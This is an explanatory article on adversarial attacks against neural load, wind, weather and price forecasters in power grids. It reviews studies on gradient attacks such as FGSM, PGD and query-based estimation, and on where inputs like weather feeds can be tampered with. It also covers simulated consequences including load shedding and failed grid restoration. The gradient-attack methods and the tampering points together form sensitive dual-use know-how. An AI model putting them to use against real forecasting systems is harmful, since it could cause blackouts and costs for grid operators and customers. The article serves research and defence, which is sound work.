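# Adversarial attacks on neural forecasters in power systems, and how well defences from image recognition carry over

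## What is an adversarial attack on a grid forecast?

An adversarial attack on a grid forecast is a small, deliberate change to the data that the forecasting model reads, computed to make the forecast badly wrong or to move it to a value the attacker wants. Operators need forecasts because electric grids store only a small part of the electricity they carry, so generation and consumption must be kept in balance constantly. Large power stations can take hours to start, and wind power can't be increased when the wind is low. Operators therefore plan ahead using forecasts, above all of load (the demand for electricity), wind power and solar power, and neural networks now produce many of these forecasts.

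### What operators forecast, and from what

Grid operators use load forecasts to decide a day ahead which generators to run (unit commitment) and to set how much each running generator produces (economic dispatch). *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) lists the usual inputs as past load, temperature forecasts, weather indicators such as sunny or rainy, and the hour, weekday and season. Short-term load forecasts typically cover one hour to one day ahead.

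Wind forecasts matter more as wind capacity grows. Germany's installed wind capacity rose from 26.9 gigawatts in 2010 to 63.9 in 2021, when wind covered about 20 percent of the country's gross electricity consumption, according to Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*. They studied one forecaster that predicts the output of single wind farms from time series of wind-speed forecasts, and another that predicts wind generation across Germany from weather maps of wind-speed forecasts. Solar forecasters commonly use irradiance or cloud forecasts alongside past output, because they need an estimate of the sunlight that will reach the panels.

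The lookback window is the stretch of past time steps that a forecaster reads for one forecast, and the horizon is the number of future steps that the forecast covers. A covariate is any input other than the past of the series being forecast, such as temperature, wind speed or the hour of the day. A load forecaster with a lookback window of 168 hours and a horizon of 24 reads the past week and returns one value for each hour of the next day. An hour later, the window moves forward one step and keeps 167 of its 168 hours. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, count $T - L - H + 1$ pairs of input and target in a series of $T$ steps, where $L$ is the length of the window and $H$ the horizon. A year of hourly data therefore gives this forecaster 8,569 heavily overlapping examples.

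Three error measures recur in the literature. Write $y_h$ for the actual value at step $h$ of the horizon and $\hat{y}_h$ for the forecast. The mean squared error (MSE), its square root (RMSE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) are

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\hat{y}_h - y_h)^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|\frac{\hat{y}_h - y_h}{y_h}\right|.$$

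Researchers usually average these over many windows. RMSE has the same unit as the forecast and gives large errors more weight. MAPE allows comparison between a big grid and a small one, but it becomes very large when the actual value is close to zero, as solar output is every evening. The three forecasters that Chen and colleagues trained on Swiss load had a MAPE between 1.51 and 1.68 percent on clean data. At a load of 8,000 megawatts (MW), an error of 1.5 percent is 120 MW.

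### How the models turn inputs into a forecast

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the window one time step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. Small learned functions called gates set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new measurement to add and how much to pass on. After the last step, a final layer converts the memory into the forecast. The gates are there because simpler recurrent networks train badly on long sequences, where the training signal from distant steps fades. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a similar network with fewer gates.

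A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over its input. Each filter is a small set of weights, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the results. On a load series, a filter might span three neighbouring hours and give a high value wherever load climbs steeply. On a weather map, it spans a patch of neighbouring grid cells, just as it would span a patch of pixels in a photograph. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer returns the forecast.

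A transformer takes in the whole window at once. It converts each time step, or each short run of steps, into a list of numbers. In an operation called attention, it then compares every list with every other and replaces each with a weighted average of them all, giving the most weight to those that match it best. After several rounds, a final layer produces the forecast. Last Monday's evening peak can therefore affect the forecast for this Monday evening without passing through 167 intermediate steps. *Mind the Intention* (2026) names Informer, Autoformer, FEDformer and PatchTST as transformers of this family and notes successful uses in power systems.

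The developer of a pretrained time-series model trains one large network on series from many fields. A utility can then feed it recent load and get a forecast with no further training, which is called zero-shot use. TimeGPT and TimesFM work this way. Time-LLM instead uses a small trained module to translate the series into a form that an existing language model can process, and to translate the result back into numbers. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models accept windows of varying length, whereas older forecasters expect a fixed size.

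Neural forecasters are differentiable functions, so an attacker can compute how the forecast error changes with the inputs and adjust the inputs to increase it. Training uses the same kind of calculation to reduce the error by adjusting the network's parameters.

### Perturbation, budget and threat model

Let $x$ be all the inputs the forecaster $f$ uses for one forecast. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, and the forecaster returns $f(x+\delta)$ instead of $f(x)$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$, usually in one of two ways. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$, each input can change by up to $\varepsilon$. Under the $L_2$ norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$, the limit applies to all the changes combined, so a large change to one input leaves less room to change the others. Budgets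 need units because an $\varepsilon$ of 4 degrees Fahrenheit and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 on rescaled data are both called "small perturbations" in the literature, and they can't be compared without knowing the scaling.

The plainest attack is untargeted and looks for the permitted perturbation that makes the error $\mathcal{L}$ as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

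A targeted attack instead minimises the distance between the forecast and values that the attacker has chosen.

Any result about attacks depends on a threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters but can still train a substitute model on similar data and attack that, or query the real forecaster and estimate the gradient from its outputs. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) notes that forecasting on cloud platforms makes such queries possible. Pretrained models can face either kind of attack. TimeGPT is available only through a paid interface, while a utility that runs an open model locally may expose every weight to an intruder.

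Threat models can be much more specific than "white-box" or "black-box". In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can query the forecaster and controls some of the meters, but not the forecasting pipeline. The attacker also knows how the defence works, but not its calibrated settings.

### A forecaster with two inputs

A toy case shows most of what matters. Suppose a forecaster predicts next hour's load in MW as

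$$800 \;-\; 0.4 \times (\text{load two hours ago}) \;+\; 1.3 \times (\text{load one hour ago}).$$

For loads of 8,000 and 8,200 MW, the forecaster predicts 800 − 3,200 + 10,660 = 8,260 MW. In this example, an attacker can change each reading by at most 100 MW, an $L_\infty$ budget of a little over one percent of the load.

| Load two hours ago (MW) | Load one hour ago (MW) | Forecast (MW) | Change (MW) |
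|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 8,200 | 8,260 | none |
| 8,100 | 8,300 | 8,350 | +90 |
| 7,900 | 8,300 | 8,430 | +170 |
| 7,900 | 8,100 | 8,170 | −90 |
| 8,100 | 8,100 | 8,090 | −170 |

An attacker who wants to raise the forecast does best by lowering the older reading and raising the newer one. The forecaster extrapolates the trend between the two hours, and this change doubles the apparent rise from 200 to 400 MW. Raising both readings is less effective because the older one has a negative coefficient, so increasing it lowers the forecast.

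The general rule follows in one line. The forecast changes by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$, where the $w_i$ are the coefficients, and each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $w_i$ and uses the full budget. The worst increase is therefore $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, here 100 × (0.4 + 1.3) = 170 MW. The signs of the coefficients fix the direction of the attack, and their sizes only determine how much damage it does. (An $L_2$ budget of 100 MW works differently. The best perturbation is then proportional to the coefficients, about −29 and +96 MW, and it adds 136 MW.)

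Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalised this arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear model has $n$ inputs, its coefficients have average magnitude $m$, and each input can move by at most $\varepsilon$, then its output can change by as much as $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs. With the same 100 MW limit on each input, a linear forecaster with 168 hourly inputs and an average coefficient magnitude of 0.05 could shift by as much as 840 MW, whereas random errors of up to 100 MW in the inputs would mostly cancel.

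They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly around a given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this from a direct test, in which networks were more nonlinear along the attack direction than along random ones. The two-hour forecaster is therefore useful for understanding why signs matter, but it is a less reliable guide to how a deep network fails.

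### Four ways to compute a perturbation

A neural network has no fixed list of coefficients, but it has a gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each input on the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, treats that gradient as if it were the list of coefficients and takes one full step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big).$$

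For a linear forecaster this finds the exact worst case, provided that the gradient is not zero. For a network the gradient changes on the way, and one large step can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed the basic iterative method, which takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips every input back to within $\varepsilon$ of its true value:

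$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big\}.$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, generalises the clipping to a projection $\Pi$ onto any set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations, and starts from a random point in that set:

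$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

With an $L_\infty$ budget, PGD differs from the basic iterative method only in its random start, because projection and clipping are the same operation. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack up to 100,000 times on single images and reached nearly the same error each time, which is why researchers treat PGD as a reasonable proxy for the strongest gradient attack. That evidence comes from small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Heinrich and colleagues dropped the random start when attacking wind forecasters because it made no significant difference in their preliminary tests.

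The momentum variant addresses black-box attacks. Many small steps can fit a perturbation so closely to one network that it fails on another. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, therefore accumulate the gradients of all earlier steps, with a decay factor $\mu$, and step along the sign of the running total:

$$g^{(k+1)} = \mu\,g^{(k)} + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(k)}),y)}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(k)}),y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(g^{(k+1)}\big).$$

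Here $g^{(0)} = 0$, and $\alpha$ is $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps, so the total perturbation never exceeds $\varepsilon$. Perturbations computed on one image classifier and tried on another, Inception v4, succeeded on 22.8 percent of images with the basic iterative method, 28.2 percent with FGSM and 48.8 percent with the momentum variant.

All four methods began with image classifiers, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy $-\log p(y\,|\,x)$, which rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. A forecast has no class label, so researchers replace the cross-entropy with the mean squared error given above and leave the rest of each algorithm unchanged.

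For a single future step, the gradient of the squared error is $2(\hat{y}-y)\nabla_x\hat{y}$, so the sign of the existing error determines whether the attack raises or lowers the forecast. If the actual load turns out to be 8,200 MW, the toy forecast of 8,260 MW is already too high and FGSM raises it to 8,430 MW, but if the actual load is 8,300 MW, FGSM lowers the forecast to 8,090 MW. The attacker can't know the actual load at the time of the attack, and using the clean forecast in its place makes the gradient exactly zero, which gives the attack no direction. The attacker can avoid this problem by starting from a random perturbation, or by pushing the forecast itself up or down and ignoring the error, as Chen's group did.

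### From images to power data

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely visible perturbation could make an image network misclassify a picture, and that the same perturbation often worked on a second network trained on different data. Researchers introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) a year later and the iterative methods by 2017, and tested all of them on pictures.

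In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) applied FGSM and the basic iterative method to forecasters that read several series at once. They believed they were the first to do so, although Chen's group had attacked load forecasters through their temperature inputs the previous year. Their power data were hourly averages of one household's meter readings from December 2006 to November 2010. A CNN, an LSTM and a GRU each read 14 hours of seven variables, including voltage and sub-metered consumption, and predicted the household's active power.

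With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, FGSM raised the RMSE by 19.9 percent for the CNN, 12.3 percent for the LSTM and 11 percent for the GRU. The basic iterative method, with 200 steps of 0.001, raised it by 25.9, 22.9 and 21.7 percent respectively. The effect on a single hour could be far larger than the average. In one hour, the CNN's forecast fell from 2.10 kilowatts to 0.37. Perturbations also transferred between models. Those computed on the CNN with the iterative method raised the LSTM's error by 18.7 percent.

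These numbers show that the image methods can be run on power data and make forecasts worse, but they are weaker evidence of how fragile the forecasters are. If Mode and Hoque rescaled each variable to run from 0 to 1, as is common, a budget of 0.2 is a fifth of the variable's range, which is hard to call imperceptible. They also compared attacked forecasts only with clean ones, so their results don't show how much of the damage random noise of the same size would have done.

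Su and colleagues describe this early work as treating time series like one-dimensional images. The claim that defences from image recognition transfer poorly to forecasters rests on three differences between forecasting and image recognition. First, neighbouring values in a series depend on one another, and each measurement appears in many successive input windows. Second, a forecaster's inputs mix megawatts, degrees, wind speeds and clock times, whereas every pixel in an image measures brightness on the same scale. Third, attackers can aim for more than a wrong label and have more ways to attack. They can push a forecast up, down or along a chosen curve, and may be able to do so by altering only a related series, a possibility that *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) examines.

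## How are the inputs reached, and what harm follows?

An attacker can change a forecast only by changing data on its way to the forecaster. Much of that data comes from outside the grid operator, and researchers most often attack the weather feed.

### Where the data come from

| Source | What it supplies | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Control-centre telemetry | Past load, measured at substations | The grid operator |
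| Smart meters | Consumption of homes and businesses | The utility, though the devices sit on customers' premises |
| Weather services | Temperature, wind and cloud forecasts | National agencies and private vendors |
| Market data platforms | Published load, wind and solar forecasts, and prices | Market bodies and the grid operators that report to them |

Substations send load measurements to the control centre over the operator's own communication network. To change them, an attacker must break into that network or tamper with equipment. Weather forecasts usually arrive over the internet through a vendor's programming interface (API). Chao, Ma and Zhang, in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, chose weather inputs as their target because such data pass through external channels, where someone could intercept or alter them, and often lack rigorous cryptographic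 authentication.

Authentication would protect only the forecast's delivery from the weather service to the utility. The service builds its forecasts mostly from observations made by others. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes a supply chain of land stations, buoys, balloons, aircraft, ships and nearly a hundred satellites, which belong to agencies in many countries. Satellites contribute close to 90 percent of the data. If someone falsifies these observations, the utility receives a correctly signed forecast that is wrong.

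Attackers who query the forecaster also need access to its output. Chen and colleagues consider such access realistic when a utility buys forecasting as a service.

### What has happened outside simulations

None of the studies in this section documents an attack on a working grid's forecast. The blackouts, extra costs and failed restarts they report all happened in simulations. The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that none has taken place, because a forecast that is wrong by a few percent looks like an ordinary bad forecast, and an operator would have little reason to investigate.

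The closest observed case is the suspected tampering with an automated weather station at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport, about which France's national weather agency, Météo-France, filed a police complaint in April 2026. On 15 April, the station's temperature reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while humidity fell abruptly, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April. Gamblers on the prediction market Polymarket had staked about $1.4 million on the highest temperatures of those two days. According to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, successful bets on 22 °C paid one user $14,000 and another $20,000, and nobody had yet confirmed the cause.

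If the suspicion is right, someone with a modest financial motive tampered with a sensor that an airport relies on. But the case shows that people notice crude tampering quickly. Amateur meteorologists and a weather-data company that monitors the station reported both jumps. The attacks in the research literature are smaller and spread over many hours. In their main tests, Chen's group changed temperatures by at most 4 °F (2.2 °C), less than half of the jump on 15 April.

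### From a forecast to a generator schedule

A wrong load forecast causes damage only when someone acts on it. Grid operators do so in two stages, and Chen's group modelled both.

The first stage is unit commitment, which takes place a day ahead. For every generator $g$ and every hour $t$, the operator decides whether the generator will be on ($u_g^t = 1$) or off ($u_g^t = 0$), and plans its output $p_g^t$. The aim is to minimise the running cost $C$ plus the cost $S$ of starting and stopping machines:

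$$\min_{u,\,p}\; C(p) + S(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_g p_g^t = \hat{L}_t, \qquad u_g^t\,p_g^{\min} \le p_g^t \le u_g^t\,p_g^{\max}, \qquad -R_g^{\text{dn}} \le p_g^{t+1} - p_g^t \le R_g^{\text{up}}.$$

The first condition requires planned generation to equal the forecast load $\hat{L}_t$. The second keeps each running generator between its minimum and maximum output. The third, the ramp limit, restricts how much a generator can change its output from one hour to the next. Further conditions require a generator to stay on or off for a minimum number of hours after each switch. The operator also schedules a spinning reserve, which is spare capacity on generators that are already running.

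The second stage is economic dispatch, which takes place when the hour arrives. The operator now knows the actual load $L_t$ and divides it as cheaply as possible among the generators $G_t$ that are on:

$$\min_{p^t}\; C(p^t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{g \in G_t} p_g^t = L_t, \qquad p_g^{\min} \le p_g^t \le p_g^{\max}.$$

If the generators in $G_t$ can't together meet $L_t$, this problem has no solution. The operator must then disconnect some customers, which is called load shedding.

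In a simple example, an operator has two generators of 1,000 MW each and a reserve requirement of 3 percent. The actual load will be 920 MW at noon and 1,080 MW in the evening. If an attacker makes the evening forecast 11 percent too low, at 961 MW, the operator plans for 990 MW including the reserve and leaves the second generator off. Evening demand then exceeds supply by 80 MW, and the second generator can't fill the gap in time because it takes hours to start. If the attacker instead makes the noon forecast 11 percent too high, at 1,021 MW, the operator starts the second generator unnecessarily and pays for the start and for running two machines at part load, but every customer has power.

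This is why a demand forecast that is too low usually does more harm than one that is too high. The opposite is true of wind and solar forecasts, because if the operator expects more wind than arrives, too few other generators will be running.

### The Swiss experiment

Chen and colleagues used hourly Swiss load data from January 2015 to May 2017 and archived day-ahead weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. They trained a plain feed-forward network, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM. The attacker could change only the temperature forecasts and didn't know the parameters of the network under attack.

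They tested two black-box methods. In "learn and attack", the attacker works from a substitute forecaster, which takes historical data to train. In "gradient estimation", the attacker only queries the real one. To find the effect of one temperature value $x_k$, the attacker raises it slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two forecasts:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} \approx \frac{f(x + \eta e_k) - f(x - \eta e_k)}{2\eta},$$

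where $\eta$ is a small number and $e_k$ is a vector with a one in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. This takes two queries for each temperature value at every step of the attack.

With changes of at most 4 °F, the MAPE rose six- to eightfold.

| Forecaster | Clean data | Learn and attack | Gradient estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
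| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Changing the temperature input by 1 °F moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours, on a grid whose load ranged from 6,500 to 9,500 MW. With a 5 °F change, errors exceeded 1,200 MW.

The researchers then passed the altered forecasts through unit commitment and economic dispatch. Over three weeks of test data, the damage was financial when the attack raised the forecast. Small perturbations mostly added start-up costs. On some days, larger ones added four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. If that is the total for the day, it raises the normal daily operating cost by 17 to 21 percent.

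Lowering the forecast did more harm. Over ten simulated weeks with a limit of 4 °F, the operator shed load on 19 of the 70 days (27 percent) under learn and attack and on 22 days (31 percent) under gradient estimation. The schedule broke ramp limits on 90 percent of days under learn and attack and 86 percent under gradient estimation. In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW generator off, and the midday load then exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. In another, the false forecast understated the steep rise in load at five and six in the morning, and the scheduled generators couldn't increase their output fast enough.

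### How far the Swiss result carries

The evidence is more convincing for the forecasting errors than for the blackouts. The simulated grid has seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 MW, so a single wrong decision can remove an eighth of Switzerland's supply. In a grid with hundreds of smaller units, each wrong decision would remove less of the supply. The model also has no imports, although Switzerland is connected to all its larger neighbours.

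The simulated grid's generating capacity exceeded the highest load by 2,400 MW. Customers lost power only because the operator had left generators out of the day-ahead schedule, which cannot be revised in the model. Real operators forecast again during the day and can see the actual load running above the forecast. They can then start fast units such as gas turbines, or buy power from a neighbouring grid. This would probably prevent many of the simulated blackouts at extra expense, though an attacker who still controls the weather feed could distort the later forecasts too.

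Reserves alone would not have covered the shortfall. At a load of 8,000 MW, a reserve of 3 percent is 240 MW, and the attack could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. Chen's group also set the reserve as a share of the forecast load, so an attack that lowers the forecast also lowers the reserve. Sizing the reserve from the largest plausible forecast error would protect an operator better, but covering 1,000 MW would require a reserve of 12.5 percent at all times.

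Chen's group doesn't report how many ramp violations occur with clean forecasts, so the ramp figures have no baseline. A clean forecast is still wrong by about 1.5 percent, and seven generators scheduled to follow it exactly might break their ramp limits fairly often without any attacker. The ramp figures of 86 to 90 percent are therefore an upper limit on what the attack caused.

Learn and attack was also tested under conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker trained the substitute on the same data as the real forecaster and knew what type of network the utility used. The researchers acknowledge that less or different data could weaken the attack. This limitation matters less because gradient estimation used no historical data and did more damage to all three forecasters. However, gradient estimation needs query access, which a utility that runs its own forecaster can refuse.

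One of the simplifications instead understates the harm. The model ignores the limits of transmission lines, while a real operator might have enough generation running but in the wrong part of the country. Chen's group therefore expected worse effects in a more detailed model.

### Restarting a grid after a blackout

Operators have much thinner margins when they restore power after a blackout. Chao and colleagues studied this case on a standard test network with 123 buses (connection points). The operator divides the network into four microgrids. Each restarts from its own local sources and reconnects customers in stages. The operator uses a load forecast to decide how much generation to plan for each stage.

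The forecasters, an LSTM and a CNN combined with an LSTM, take as input 72 hours of weather and load data for typical US buildings. Chao's group designed a sparse attack that ranks the weather entries by their effect on the forecast and changes only the top few. When it changed ten entries, the attack increased the mean squared error on average 2.4 times as much as PGD did for the LSTM, and 3.4 times as much for the combined network.

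An attacker who can change every entry can always copy the sparse attack, so changing fewer inputs should not be more powerful. The sparse attack's apparent advantage probably comes from how the two attacks were compared. In the restoration tests, PGD changed 72 entries, which matches a single weather variable over the whole window, while the sparse attack could choose among four variables. The sparse algorithm also picks its entries afresh at every step, so it may alter more than ten in total. The result does support the narrower claim that a forecaster's sensitivity to weather is concentrated in a few hours and variables.

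The researchers planned the restoration with attacked forecasts for seven buses, and then checked each stage against the actual load.

| Microgrid | Fewest entries that caused a failure | First stage to fail | Load left without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none found | none | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 81.0% |

The failures follow from how the microgrids balance supply and demand. Most sources are inverters (the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid) that deliver a fixed output set in advance from the forecast. One "grid-forming" inverter in each microgrid has to cover any difference between the plan and actual conditions. It can use its full capacity in the first stage, but from the second stage on, the model limits how much its output may change between stages, because a sudden large change could pull the microgrid's frequency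 too low.

In microgrid 4, the actual load in the first stage was 669 kilowatts (kW) against a forecast of 648, and the grid-forming inverter covered the 21 kW shortfall. In the second stage, the load was 2,844 kW against a forecast of 2,822. The gap was almost the same, but the plan had no workable solution, and four fifths of the microgrid's load stayed without power.

That second gap is 0.8 percent of the load. The Swiss forecasters had errors about twice that size on clean data, even though load is easier to predict for a whole country than for a few streets. Demand after a blackout is also unusually uncertain, because heaters and refrigerators restart together. In the study's settings, a home reconnected in the morning at first draws 2.33 times its normal power. Chao's group assumed an accurate forecaster to isolate the effect of the attack, but a restoration plan that fails when demand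 is 0.8 percent above the forecast would often fail without an attacker.

The study is therefore stronger evidence that margins are thin than that the attack is powerful. The remedies it proposes would help against both kinds of error. The operator can let the fixed-output inverters carry more of the load in early stages, so that the grid-forming inverter has room to respond later, and can vary the reserves it holds from stage to stage. A gap of 22 kW is small enough that a crew might close it by leaving a few customers disconnected for another stage, but the simulation counts the whole stage as a failure.

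### False observations in an AI weather model

The Swiss experiment started from altered temperature forecasts and did not show how an attacker would produce them. Imgrund and colleagues show one way, which is to alter the observations that an AI weather model uses so that it produces a false forecast. They attacked GenCast, a Google model that predicts the state of the global atmosphere 12 hours ahead from the two most recent states. To forecast further ahead, GenCast uses its own predictions as inputs.

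Weather agencies first combine scattered observations into one global grid, a process called data assimilation. In this study, the grid had 65,160 points and more than five million values. The attack added noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.25 percent of the usual error in the agencies' short-range estimates to these values. The researchers equate this with changing less than 0.1 percent of the measurements, comparable to tampering with a single satellite.

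The attack targeted 100 randomly chosen populous places, from mid-sized cities to Los Angeles, and aimed to create false extreme weather in forecasts two days ahead. At the full budget, it added an average of 30.7 metres per second to wind speed, 24.6 °C to temperature, or 221 millimetres to 12-hour rainfall. About a third of the budget was enough to create a false wind or temperature extreme. A statistical test given the exact normal noise level, which no real agency has, would have detected about 3 percent of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2 percent of the rain attacks.

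Other groups have found similar weaknesses. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) steered an AI weather model towards chosen outcomes by making small changes to its starting conditions. *FABLE* (2025) presents an attack that targets a chosen region.

None of this work simulates a power grid, but errors in a weather forecast can affect one directly. Below a turbine's rated wind speed, its output grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed. If the forecast rises from 8 to 9 metres per second, the expected output rises by about 42 percent, and the operator schedules fewer other generators. An attacker therefore doesn't need to fake a hurricane forecast to disrupt a grid. A temperature error of 2 °C (3.6 °F) would be close to the 4 °F limit in the main Swiss tests.

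Imgrund's group acknowledges obstacles to the attack. The attacker needs the weather model's parameters, which are public for many leading models. Without them, a black-box attack might take 1,000 queries, or 500 days with a model that runs once every 12 hours. The group altered the finished grid of values, whereas a real attacker could change only the observations that go into it.

Re-forecasting is the main protection here. A new weather forecast replaces the old one every few hours, so the attacker has to keep falsifying data until someone acts on the result. For unit commitment, that means continuing until the day-ahead schedule is fixed. If the falsification then stops, later forecasts will expose the error while there may still be time to start fast generators. Agencies could also compare the AI forecast with a traditional physical simulation, which would catch some invented storms.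 But an operator who runs the comparison only when the AI model predicts extreme weather would not check a forecast from which the attacker had removed a real storm.

### Factories that follow price forecasts

In demand response, consumers move their electricity use to cheaper hours. This helps balance a grid with a lot of wind and solar power, but it also makes more decisions depend on forecasts. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, measured what false data would cost a factory that shifts its electricity use in this way.

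The researchers trained a CNN to predict German day-ahead electricity prices from the published load, wind and solar forecasts and the previous day's prices. A scheduling program then chose the cheapest hours to run the plant, within limits on its power, storage and daily production. The attacker knew the price model's parameters and altered its inputs. The researchers judged that a person might overlook changes of up to 0.1, on a scale where 1 is roughly one standard deviation of the input.

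In the study, an attack that made the price error as large as possible caused two to three times as much forecasting error as a "mirror" attack, which pushed the forecast towards an upside-down version of the day's prices. However, the mirror attack cost the factory more.

Suppose, for example, that electricity will cost €40 in the first hour and €80 in the second, and the plant must run for one of them. If an attack lowers both forecasts by €20, the error is large, but the plant still runs in the first hour and loses nothing. More generally, the plant must buy a fixed amount of electricity each day, so adding the same sum to every hour's forecast price raises the expected cost of all schedules equally and leaves the cheapest one unchanged. The mirror attack aims at a forecast of €120 and €0. If it succeeds, the plant runs in the second hour and pays €80 instead of €40.

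Kortmann and Cramer simulated four types of electrolysis plant for November 2024, with these results for the mirror attack:

| Plant | Saving from demand response | Extra cost at 0.1 | Extra cost at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At an attack strength of 0.1, every plant kept more than 90 percent of its saving. Only the aluminium plant ever did worse than if it had run steadily all month, and only under changes large enough for a person to spot. In a separate test with a generic plant, a more flexible plant lost more euros under strong attacks but kept about the same share of its saving. Season mattered more than flexibility. In summer, midday solar power shapes prices so strongly that they were hard to invert, and demand response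 still saved money at 0.5. In winter, the same attack removed nearly all of the saving.

Demand response therefore exposes the factory to some added risk but remains worthwhile. The plant can shift only as much production as its storage and spare capacity allow, which prevents much of the error from affecting it. Kortmann and Cramer considered only the day-ahead market. A plant that could adjust its purchases during the day might recover more of the loss.

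The study measures only electricity bills, not whether demand response makes the grid itself more vulnerable. Many plants could use the same published forecasts and shift their demand to the same hour because it is wrongly forecast to be cheap. The simulated hydrogen plant can vary its demand between about 26 and 125 MW within an hour, so two such plants going from minimum to maximum together would add almost 200 MW. That is most of the 240 MW reserve in the Swiss model at a load of 8,000 MW. The load forecast would not include this increase unless the operator's forecaster could anticipate how the plants would respond to the false prices.

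## What changes when the inputs are a time series?

An image classifier processes each photograph separately, so an attacker can alter one without considering the others. A grid forecaster uses the same measurement in many forecasts. With hourly forecasts and a lookback window of 96 hours, the load at noon on Monday appears in 96 consecutive forecasts, first as the newest input and finally as the oldest. If an attacker falsifies that reading before it enters the utility's records, all 96 forecasts use the same false value. An attack borrowed from image recognition would compute a new perturbation for each window, and might need 96 different false values for the same hour.

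Su and colleagues point out that repeatedly changing the same reading is easy to detect. If an intruder between the records and the forecaster sent a different value for Monday noon every hour, anyone who compared two successive windows would notice that a past measurement had changed.

This constraint is weaker for some inputs and decisions. Weather services reissue their forecasts every few hours, so the temperature predicted for a given hour changes even without an attack. Unit commitment relies on one load forecast a day, so an attacker who wants to spoil only tomorrow's schedule can alter a single window, with as much freedom as someone attacking a photograph. Spoiling every day's schedule leaves less freedom because, with a lookback of 168 hours, the windows for two successive days share 144 readings.

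### What the constraint costs an attacker

The two-hour example forecaster shows what the attacker loses. Let $p_t$ be the false amount added to the load reading of hour $t$, with a limit of 100 MW in either direction. The forecast for the following hour then changes by

$$\Delta_{t+1} = 1.3\,p_t - 0.4\,p_{t-1}.$$

If the attacker could perturb each window separately, they could raise every forecast by 170 MW by making the newer reading 100 MW too high and the older one 100 MW too low. But if each hour's reading can have only one false value, this works only once, because the reading that was 100 MW too high becomes the older reading an hour later, when the attacker needs it to be 100 MW too low.

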